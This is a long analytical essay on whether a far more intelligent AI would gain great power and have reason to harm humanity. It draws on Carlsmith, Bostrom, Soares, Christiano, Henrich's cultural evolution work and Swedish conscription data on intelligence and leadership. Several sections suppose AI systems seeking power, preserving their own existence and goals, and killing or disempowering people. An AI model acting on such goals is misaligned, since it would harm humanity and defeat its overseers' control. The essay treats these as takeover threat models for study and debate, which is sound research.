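# Would a much more intelligent AI be much more powerful, and would it have reason to destroy humanity?

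## The two questions and the argument that joins them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's control over its own future. The idea dates back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that was better than any person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Such a machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than the best humans in nearly every field.

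The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, start from Good's passage and boil the modern argument down to two premises. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Spread out a little further, the argument is a chain:

1. An AI becomes much more intelligent than any human.
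2. Its intelligence makes it much more powerful.
3. It has reason to use that power against humans.
4. Nobody stops it.

The step from intelligence to power raises the question of what such a system could do, and the step from power to harm raises the question of why it would do it. A person can accept either step and reject the other. Someone might believe that a superintelligence could defeat every army on Earth but see no reason why it would want to. Someone else might expect AI systems to have dreadful goals but think that a system with no money or body would be about as dangerous as a brilliant prisoner. Neither is worried, but they should look for different evidence and favour different precautions. The first person is relying on the system's good motives and has to care about how companies train it, while the second is relying on its weak abilities and has to care about what permissions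 companies give it.

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, makes the same distinction in a longer argument. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) sets out the steps: a superintelligent agent appears, it has or acquires the knowledge it needs, it uses that knowledge to gain control, and the knowledge and control together make it capable of catastrophe. The final, separate condition is that it misuses this capability. Luuk accepts for the sake of argument that misuse would follow quickly, and disputes the earlier steps.

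### Intelligence, power and access

How hard the ability question is depends on what "intelligence" means. Some definitions equate it with success. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whom Müller and Cannon quote, drew on more than 70 earlier definitions and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". If intelligence means this, a more intelligent AI is better at achieving its goals, and "intelligence brings power" is almost true by definition. The exception is that an agent could do well across most environments and still be helpless in the one it is in. The definition also ranks people oddly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* that it would make heads of state the most intelligent people alive.

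The other family treats intelligence as the mental skill of finding out what is true and which actions would reach a goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, takes this view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which much of the debate now uses as its reference point. He uses "more intelligent" to mean only better at things like planning, learning, deducing and remembering, and expressly sets aside any broader sense such as "achieving objectives".

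Luuk turns the idea into a measurement. Two systems with the same knowledge and the same computing budget each produce a ranked list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a weight, with larger weights near the top of the list, and a system's score is the weight of the hypotheses that pass testing divided by the total weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a system whose first and third hypotheses pass scores 4/6. The system with the higher average score over many tasks is the more intelligent one. This measure doesn't include power, and a system could score highest while being able to do nothing except print its list, so whether its skill would bring power is an empirical question.

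Power is the ability to change what happens in the world, whether it comes from intelligence, wealth, weapons, authority, allies or anything else. Carlsmith defines it slightly differently, as roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. This makes power useful for most goals by definition, so it settles part of the question about motive in the same way that the success definition settles part of the question about ability. We still need evidence about whether agents would seek power and how far they would go to get it.

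Access is the set of actions an agent can carry out, given its permissions, tools and standing. It is narrower than power, and Luuk calls it "control". A night guard with the keys has more access to a vault than a Nobel laureate does. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) compares a Stone Age genius, who may struggle all day for a pot of water, with an average American, who can get drinks from across the oceans. Grace also lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness among the things besides intelligence that help an agent gain power.

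Luuk proposes scoring an agent's intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and calculating its competence, meaning its real-world impact, as I×K×C + K×C + C. An agent with perfect intelligence and knowledge but control of only 0.1 scores 0.3, while one with no intelligence or knowledge but full control scores 1. The formula is a schematic assumption supported by plausibility arguments rather than measurements. It also leaves the main dispute open, because C need not stay fixed. Luuk counts hacking and coercion as ways of enlarging control, and a defender of the original chain of argument will say that a very intelligent agent would be good at doing this.

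### Goals, and what follows from having them

Saying that an AI has a goal describes how it chooses, not whether it has feelings. Carlsmith's test is whether the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, or does something close enough to this that the description predicts its behaviour.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. For a woman who swims because she loves it, swimming is a final goal, and waking at six to reach the pool before work is an instrumental one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based two claims on this distinction, and most of the argument about an AI's motives comes from them.

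*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. For example, changing the difficulty setting of a chess program on a phone changes how well it plays, but its goal is still to win. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

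Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could be highly intelligent without being kind, but not that such a machine is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk establish only the possibility and then proceed as though they had shown that hostile AI is probable. The post seems right that Bostrom's thesis can't support the stronger claim without further premises.

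Some critics reject even the modest claim. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs, so it is unrealistic to separate intelligence completely from values. But this is evidence about evolved minds, and Bostrom's claim covers every possible mind. Values that come with intelligence, such as a tiger's, are also not necessarily ones that humans would like.

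Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. People who imagine a superintelligence slipping out of control picture something like a human mind but more intelligent, which could reflect on its goals and revise them. The claim that any intelligence can go with any goal is about a narrower skill, finding the means to given ends. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

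One reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), argues that the narrower skill is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon had doubted this because their example of superhuman means-end reasoning was game-playing programs, which have no information about anything outside the game. That example is weaker evidence now that language models have been trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. The point about reflection is harder to dismiss, but it is only partly reassuring because an AI that can revise its goals might revise them in any direction.

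Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental ones. For example, people who want very different things nearly all file tax returns, because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of whatever they want. Likewise, an AI with almost any long-term goal, such as the stock example of making paperclips, would do better at it by continuing to exist, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise reasons to do these things. The two questions are therefore separable but not quite independent, since greater intelligence could increase the motive as well as the ability.

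The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the word "convergence" hides two jumps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents to reach many different goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The case for catastrophe depends on the last of the three claims, and most definitions of instrumental convergence state only the first. Thorstad also denies that a well-known group of theorems establishes the last claim. The bank example assumes an agent that has those other values, and the two sides disagree about whether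 AI systems will have them and give them enough weight.

### Four outcomes that people run together

People who ask whether AI would "destroy humanity" can have quite different events in mind.

An AI that hates people, as in films, has harming them as one of its final goals. Such hatred plays little part in the serious argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain why an AI indifferent to people would kill them. In a reply to the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano mentions that AI systems "may just not like humans very much", but only as one possibility in a list.

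An AI with no such dislike might still kill people as a means to something else. Soares argues, for example, that people who have just built one superintelligence could build a rival to it, and that getting rid of them may be easier than guarding against whatever they build next. Christiano finds killing to win a conflict most plausible when an AI is fairly weak and in the middle of a takeover, because it might have no other way to make sure humans aren't a threat.

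An AI could kill people as a side effect without having any plan that involves them, just as a developer who drains a marsh kills the frogs without thinking about them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems don't care about humans and are using the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". His post imagines an AI enclosing the Sun to collect its energy while the Earth freezes. Christiano thinks a scenario in which runaway industrial growth wrecks the climate is more important and easier to believe.

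Humanity could also lose its say over the future while everyone stays alive, which is called disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a takeover or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. At present, economies and governments have to serve people reasonably well because they depend on people's participation. In the United States, wages make up around 60% of GDP, and consumer spending around 70%. If AI systems do the work and make the decisions more cheaply, people lose that leverage. In the milder case, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food even though the economy is booming by the usual measures. Extinction could follow later as a result of the loss of power.

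To "prioritise" the destruction of humanity, an AI would have to choose it over other uses of its effort. It would do so if it hated people, or if it judged that killing them served its plans better than alternatives such as bargaining with them, confining them or leaving them alone. A general interest in gaining power doesn't by itself make killing the better option, because the alternatives may take little effort. Christiano argues that sparing people would take so little of a very powerful AI's resources that even a faint preference for or against them would decide whether they survived. In the side-effect case, the AI gives human survival too little weight, or none, which may be enough to kill everyone even though the AI doesn't prioritise destruction.

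### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith gives the most careful single statement of the whole argument. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also plan in pursuit of objectives and understand how gaining power over people would affect those objectives. The argument doesn't require a superintelligence or a single dominant AI. The table summarizes Carlsmith's premises, using labels that Thorstad added.

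| Premise | What it claims | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | Ability |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build and deploy them | Neither; it concerns human choices |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | Motive |
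| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | Motive, and some ability |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Ability, how far the motive goes, and whether anyone stops it |
| Catastrophe | That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | Neither; it is a judgement of value |

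"Alignment" here means that an AI's goals match those its makers intended; a misaligned AI has goals that differ. Thorstad observes that the usual defences of Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking both rely on instrumental convergence, so a weakness in that idea would weaken both premises. Carlsmith partly answers the question about ability by defining the systems as good at tasks that bring power. The doubts that Grace and Luuk raise about access therefore come up again under Disempowerment, where it matters what such systems can get hold of and how people respond.

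Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of the six probabilities. In 2021 Carlsmith put the total at about 5% by 2070. He called that estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. His 2021 estimate gave Possibility about 65%. Dividing 5% by 65% leaves roughly 8% for the other five premises together, so most of his doubt in 2021 was about what happens once people can build these systems. Strong doubt about a single premise is also enough to make the whole argument improbable. Somebody who gives Disempowerment a 1% chance, given everything before it, can't put the whole argument above 1%, however bad they expect the motives of AI systems to be.

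Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares think a much more intelligent AI would have both the ability and the motive to destroy humanity. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, reports that in their book they argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. A review in Lawfare answers that they have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Carlsmith finds both steps plausible enough to be alarming but is far from certain of either. Those who doubt the ability include Luuk and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor divide "intelligence" into capability and power, and expect people and organisations to keep most of the control. Thorstad is among those who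 doubt the motive. Grace objects to both steps but allows that some of the gaps she finds can probably be filled.

Kulveit and colleagues differ from all of these because, in their account, humanity could lose its future without any AI seeking power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios, which it says all assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence.

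## Humans and chimpanzees: does a better brain explain human dominance?

A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but whether there are any gorillas left in a hundred years depends mostly on what people do. This comparison is the best-known argument that intelligence brings power. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, "but we have cleverer brains", and humans owe their dominant position to those brains. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on them as the gorillas' fate now depends on humanity.

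The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", and Carlsmith lists several other writers who use some version of it. Yudkowsky prefers to use chimpanzees as the example. According to the post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, he did so in 2017 when answering François Chollet, an AI researcher who doubted that an AI could rapidly make itself far more intelligent. The argument is only about ability. Gorillas are at risk partly because people want land and timber, and the comparison doesn't show what an AI would want.

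The post describes the analogy as compelling but objects that it rests on a single case. If greater intelligence generally brought control, we should see the same pattern among other animals, and mostly we don't. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Grace similarly notes that elephants don't rule gnats. So either humans crossed some threshold that chimpanzees and elephants never reached, or something besides intelligence explains much of human dominance.

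### The objection from timing

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argues for the second possibility in his book *Better without AI*. He complains that writers on AI risk assume superintelligence would bring superpowers and hardly ever explain how. For hundreds of thousands of years, he writes, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that made a big difference only began to accumulate a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, the gradual change in knowledge and practices as people copy, alter and pass them on. The industrial revolution brought another huge increase in power, and a rise in innate intelligence almost certainly didn't cause it.

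If human brains stayed much the same while human power multiplied, better brains can't explain that growth. Vinding (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Early humans presumably had about as much potential to learn mathematics and science as people do now, but nobody around them knew any to teach them.

Chapman overstates the first half of his case. *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* says the human capacity for complex culture probably began about 250,000 years ago, and credits the culture that followed with letting people spread to the most marginal regions of the world. People were living in Australia some 60,000 years ago, while wild chimpanzees still live only in Africa. Foragers who can live in a desert or on the Arctic coast have a kind of power that no other ape has, and people gained it long before farming or writing. The second half of his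 case seems much harder to dispute, because people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without a new brain.

### What happens to clever people without the right culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has done the most to develop this objection, and he often supports it with cases of lost explorers. In his lecture slides on *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), he describes the expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led across Australia in 1860. They became trapped along Cooper's Creek and couldn't hunt or fish enough to feed themselves. They had seen local people making bread from nardoo, an aquatic fern, so they made it too.

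Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, which the body needs to use the nutrients in food. The Yandruwandha, who lived there, roasted the spores, ground the flour with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the food less toxic. BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* describes the explorers as full but starving. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King went to the Yandruwandha for help, and they kept him alive for months until a rescue party came.

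The explorers presumably had brains as good as those of the people who fed them, so they lacked knowledge. They had also watched part of the process, but their intelligence wasn't enough for them to work out which steps mattered. Henrich remarks that any local adolescent could have found water, caught fish and made the traps that these men couldn't.

Better-prepared groups have failed too, which weakens the objection that starving men with a few months to live are a poor test of what intelligence can do. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes 27 Americans under Lieutenant Isaac Strain who set out across Panama in 1854 with ample supplies, ignoring advice from the local Cuna. After their fishhook broke, they couldn't make another that worked, and they kept poisoning themselves with plants and animals, including a toad. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides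 found the rest. Henrich thinks monkeys from some other forest would have managed better than the men did.

Henrich attributes human success to what he calls the collective brain. People copy the most successful people around them, add small improvements or lucky mistakes, and pass on the result. Over many generations, this produces techniques that nobody could have invented alone and that their users may not understand. Larger and better-connected populations should therefore develop more complex technology, even if their members are no more intelligent.

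Henrich's most striking example is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from the rest of Australia, and its population was about 4,000 when Europeans arrived. Over thousands of years the Tasmanians lost, or never developed, fishing spears, bone tools, boomerangs and cold-weather clothing, and they ended up with about 24 tools. Across the strait, people in Victoria had nearly all of those plus hundreds of others. Henrich thinks inborn differences are an unlikely explanation. He also cites a study by Kline and Boyd, who found that larger island populations in Oceania had more tools and more complex ones. That study covers only ten societies, though, and Tasmania is a single island whose history we have to reconstruct from archaeology.

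Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna tried to reproduce the effect in a laboratory. They had 100 people try to copy a target image using complicated editing software. Each person could write up to two pages of advice for the next "generation", and was paid partly according to how well their student did. In one condition people learned from a single predecessor, and in the other from five. By the tenth generation, everybody in the five-teacher condition was more skilled than everybody in the one-teacher condition. Each condition had only five people per generation, but the result is what the theory predicts, and intelligence can't easily explain the difference.

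Henrich sums up his view as "It's not our intelligence". He means inborn problem-solving ability, because he also thinks culture makes people cleverer. A modern adult has inherited number systems, a huge vocabulary and concepts such as the lever and the spring from their culture, and he compares these to software running on old hardware. If intelligence is a mental skill, someone who has learned algebra and mechanics has more of it than they would have had in the Stone Age. So Henrich's evidence counts strongly against better brains as the explanation for humans' recent growth in power, but less strongly against better thinking.

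### Toddlers against apes

None of these cases compares humans with another species, but Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) did so directly in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from starting school.

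The researchers wanted to decide between two explanations of what is special about human minds. One is that humans simply have more general intelligence, such as better memory and faster learning, in which case children should beat apes by about the same margin on every task. The other is that humans evolved particular skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and later use these to gain most of their other abilities. Then, at some age, children should be no better than apes at tasks involving objects but already far better at social tasks.

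Each participant did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. In a typical physical task, an experimenter hid a reward under one of three cups, moved the cups around and let the participant choose. In the social learning task, the participant watched someone get a reward out of a tube by a method that wasn't obvious, and then tried it. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

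| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space (tracking hidden rewards) | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality (including tools) | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (gaze and intentions) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

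Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children got about twice as many of the social ones right. The gap was very large for social learning, the skill Henrich's theory most depends on. Chimpanzees were better at using a stick to reach a reward: 74% of them succeeded, compared with 23% of the children, though each participant had only one try.

However, children beat chimpanzees on the other three causality tasks, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the food. Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the distinctive human skill might be a more general ability to reason about hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That ability would look more like general intelligence.

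The subjects' ages also matter. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so toddlers tied with half-grown or adult apes on the physical tasks. Henrich notes in his slides that humans get much smarter between two and a half and twenty-five, while apes don't. Herrmann and colleagues attribute most of this later growth to learning from other people, but children's brains are also developing during those years, and a test at a single age can't separate the two effects.

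Other researchers doubt that the social comparison was fair. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* objects that studies like this one test apes in cages and children outside them, and that the groups also differ in age and preparation. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this, reporting that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference between using a human and using another ape as the partner. They also reported that the children in their study were shyer than the apes with new people and objects.

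*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports a more worrying result. Eighteen macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, did about as well as the apes overall on the same tests. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only on spatial understanding and tool use, not on any of the social tasks. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a version for parrots, which often performed at chance level but still matched the chimpanzees on the social tasks. Perhaps brain size matters less than people assume. It is equally possible that the tests, which researchers designed with human skills in mind, are too hard or too strange for most animals and so can't show how the animals differ from each other. I don't expect better tests to remove the gap between children and chimpanzees in social learning, because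 it is so large, but its exact size means little.

### Culture also needs a mind

The Herrmann experiment supports Henrich, but it also supports the species argument, because learning from others is a mental ability and humans are much better at it. The sanctuary chimpanzees had grown up in close contact with humans who fed and cared for them, yet they copied the demonstrated solution only a tenth of the time. Living near people who have culture is evidently not enough to acquire it. Carlsmith's account of human power already allows for this, because he counts communicating and cooperating as part of intelligence and says that people use these abilities "in the context of the culture and technology we inherit and create".

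Several researchers on culture also give individual ability a necessary role. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes learning, creativity and selective imitation as forces that drive cultural evolution, so that relatively weak intelligence, applied by a whole population for generations, can outdo any single genius. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* finds that populations of agents with too little capacity can't support reliable social learning, because nobody in them does anything well enough to be worth copying, while populations with a great deal of capacity hardly need social learning. The paper suggests that this may apply to real species, but only as a hypothesis for future work.

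It is less clear that a better brain came first. Henrich thinks that ecological change started cultural accumulation in an ancestral ape, and that the need to store and pass on a growing body of knowledge then drove the brain's expansion over the last two million years. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, give more weight to how foragers moved between camps and cooperated with people they weren't related to. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* summarises an older view, that humans occupy a "cognitive niche" and succeed mainly by thinking. The forecast about AI doesn't depend much on who is right about the order of events, since it is largely their minds that keep chimpanzees today from taking part in human culture.

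### An AI would not start in the Stone Age

Even if Henrich is right that human power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, that is little comfort, because an AI doesn't have to accumulate its own. AI developers train systems on a large part of what people have written down. For example, Burke and Wills needed somebody to explain how to prepare nardoo, and a BBC website now explains it.

Grace, who uses the cultural objection against the usual argument for AI risk, concedes much of this. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than humans at drawing on humanity's stockpile of information and at coordinating, so the objection may leave them in a stronger position than the simple story about clever individuals would. She adds that some knowledge isn't written down. People pick up habits by living among others, and a factory embodies design work that even its owner may be unable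 to explain. Henrich gives an example of knowledge that its users didn't know they had. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and prevents pellagra, a deficiency disease. When researchers asked cooks why they added the ash, the cooks said it was just their custom.

Gaps like this will probably slow an AI down in some practical fields, but I doubt they are a lasting barrier. Scientists have now written down the chemistry of the ash, and an AI with cameras, instruments or human helpers could learn other things that no one has written down.

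Access is a more serious problem. King survived because the Yandruwandha chose to feed him, and most people in a modern society similarly get their power by being allowed to work, trade, own things and vote. Grace argues that an AI's power would depend on which of these society allows it to do. If it earns money for its owners and owns nothing itself, its work adds to their power. She also warns against comparing one AI with the achievements of a whole civilisation. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, so we shouldn't expect a system somewhat more intelligent than one person to build even better weapons by itself.

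But an AI need not be alone. Carlsmith notes that artificial systems are much easier to duplicate than brains, that information passes between them more easily, and that they could form groups and build technology as people do. A reader's reply to Grace's essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, adds that they may think several orders of magnitude faster than people. If Henrich is right that large, well-connected populations produce power, then a hundred thousand fast copies in constant contact would be a formidable collective brain, and his theory would be a reason for alarm about AI rather than an objection to it.

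But the copies need computers, which somebody has to own and pay for. What one copy of a language model learns during a task doesn't reach the others unless it leaves notes that they read or its developers train the lesson into the model. The copies are also alike. The participants with five teachers in Henrich's experiment presumably benefited because the teachers had found different tricks, and five identical teachers would have been little better than one. Copies would need some way to try different things, though giving them different tasks and experiences might be enough.

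### How much one precedent can show

Humans could learn from each other, accumulate knowledge and act together in large numbers. They came to control the fate of species that couldn't, and they needed a certain kind of mind to do so. But a better brain alone doesn't give an animal control, as elephants and mice show. Burke and his men were intelligent, yet they starved at Cooper's Creek beside people who were eating well. Applied to AI, this makes the danger depend on whether many systems could build up knowledge and act on it without human permission. A single brilliant system with no means of acting would be in a position more like Burke's.

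Even this version only weakly supports a forecast. If humans came to dominate by crossing a threshold into cumulative culture, an AI that crossed it too would only be joining them. People can read what an AI writes, use its inventions and build other AI systems to check it, none of which chimpanzees could do with humans. The AI's advantage would have to come from being faster, more numerous or better at the same things. That could still be decisive, but we can't infer from the history of apes how large the advantage would need to be. That history also doesn't support the idea of a sudden takeover, since humans took at least tens of thousands of years to get from better minds to control of the planet. But an AI that begins with all of humanity's written knowledge could be much quicker.

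Carlsmith calls the species argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", which seems about right. He thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing deliberate to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many parts of the process that produces AI systems. They choose how to train the systems, how many copies to run and what those copies may access. The precedent is a good reason to take those choices seriously, but it doesn't show whether people will make them well.

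## Leaders, scientists and conquerors: intelligence and power among people

Only one species of ape has taken over the planet, but billions of people differ in intelligence and power, so they offer many more cases to compare. If intelligence brings power, the most intelligent people should usually be the most powerful. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that they aren't. Defining intelligence as success in reaching goals would make them powerful by definition, so Patel considers skill with abstract ideas instead. If that skill brought power, physicists would run the world. Patel suspects that it predicts extreme power even less well than height does, although he gives no figures.

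Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the US government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning and left out most of what matters elsewhere.

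Patel applies this to AI, arguing that companies are making their systems more intelligent by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that being good at coding isn't what makes people powerful. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but doesn't think current training is strongly connected with them.

That seems right about winning elections, but less right about other routes to power. Someone who writes excellent software already has some of the skills needed to break into other people's software, and a hacker doesn't need anyone's trust. Social skill may also be less separate from intelligence than Patel's contrast suggests. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* attributes much of what people call charm to social intelligence. If so, the physicists have only some of the mental skills that bring power, and an AI could learn the others.

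### What Swedish army tests say about mayors and doctors

Patel's remark about physicists is an impression, but economists have measured something close to it in Sweden, which used to test nearly all its young men for military service. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues matched the test results of men born between 1951 and 1980 with records of their jobs and earnings, whether they ran for office, and whether they won.

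Most of the men took the test at 18. It covered problem solving, technical understanding, and verbal, numerical and spatial reasoning. The army converted the results to a scale from 1 to 9. The middle 20% of men got a 5, the next 17% a 6, the next 12% a 7, the next 7% an 8 and the top 4% a 9. Below the middle, the same shares got a 4, 3, 2 and 1. Better results led to better postings, so the men had a reason to try.

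Psychologists also interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and rated their leadership from 1 to 9. The rating covered behaviour such as taking responsibility, persevering and coping with stress.

The standard deviation measures how spread out people's cognitive scores are, which makes it a useful unit for comparing occupations. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. Men in general averaged 5.1, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Mayors averaged 6.2, so they were (6.2 − 5.1) / 1.9, or about 0.6 standard deviations, above the average man. The table gives the equivalent figures for other occupations, using data for 2011.

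| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score | Yearly pay (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
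| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 513 |

The average mayor scored higher in cognitive ability than roughly 72% of men, and the average doctor higher than 89%. Political scientists scored higher than politicians. Chief executives of large firms scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower than doctors but earned three times as much. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use these figures to argue that jobs involving long-term decisions seem to demand less cognitive ability than medicine or law, yet pay more.

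The evidence so far supports Patel, but scores also rise with rank inside each career. Across six elections from 1991 to 2010, candidates who failed to win a council seat averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. (These averages are slightly higher than those in the table because they cover more years.) The heads of larger firms also outscored the heads of smaller ones.

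Family background doesn't explain most of this. Elected politicians scored well above their brothers, and that gap was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. Taken alone, the evidence from either politics or business suggests that intelligence helps people gain power.

Dal Bó and colleagues suggest one reason, which is that Swedish parties watch their members compete to produce good arguments and proposals, and seem to move the more able ones up the list of candidates. This tendency appears stronger where elections are close. People may therefore give authority to those who have shown ability, so authority and intelligence are not simply rival explanations of power.

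Other traits matter too. Academic economists scored higher than mayors on the cognitive test but lower on leadership. Among men in general, the correlation between the two scores was 0.34, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That figure may overstate how closely the traits are related, because the psychologists saw each man's cognitive result before interviewing him.

The table also doesn't separate ability from choice. An economist may not want to be a mayor, and many doctors presumably wanted to practise medicine. The scores describe the people who ended up in each job, so they can't show who else would have succeeded if they had tried. This matters because the worry about AI concerns systems that do have a reason to seek power. A Swedish mayor, who runs schools and care for the elderly and answers to voters, is also very different from a dictator. And the scores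 cover only men, in a stable democracy.

### From a clever person to a far cleverer machine

A weak relationship between intelligence and power among people would not by itself show that a superintelligence wouldn't be very powerful, because a superintelligence would be outside the range of intelligence for which anybody has data.

For the Swedish data, Dal Bó and colleagues gave each person an earnings score, which measures how much they earned compared with people of similar age, education, industry and place. It had a correlation of 0.17 with the cognitive score. If the relationship is a straight line, a man one standard deviation above average on the cognitive score would be expected to be 0.17 standard deviations above average on earnings. By the same rough calculation, a mind 20 standard deviations above average would be expected to be 3.4 above average on earnings, a level that about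 one person in 3,000 reaches on a bell curve, which would mean high pay but not control of the world.

That last figure is not credible. The earnings score removes much of the benefit that clever people get from staying longer in education. More importantly, there is no reason to think the line stays straight. It might flatten. Barak and Edelman expect this because they think the world is too chaotic for superhuman long-term plans to work. It might also bend sharply upwards, as it may have done when humans became able to accumulate culture. The test also gives the whole top 4% the same score, so it cannot distinguish an exceptional man from a merely bright one.

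A weak correlation between intelligence and power can also arise because people don't differ much in intelligence. If racing rules keep every engine within a few per cent of the same power, drivers and tyres will decide most races, and engine power will hardly predict who wins. Ten times the power could still make a difference, though it might also make the car too hard to keep on the track.

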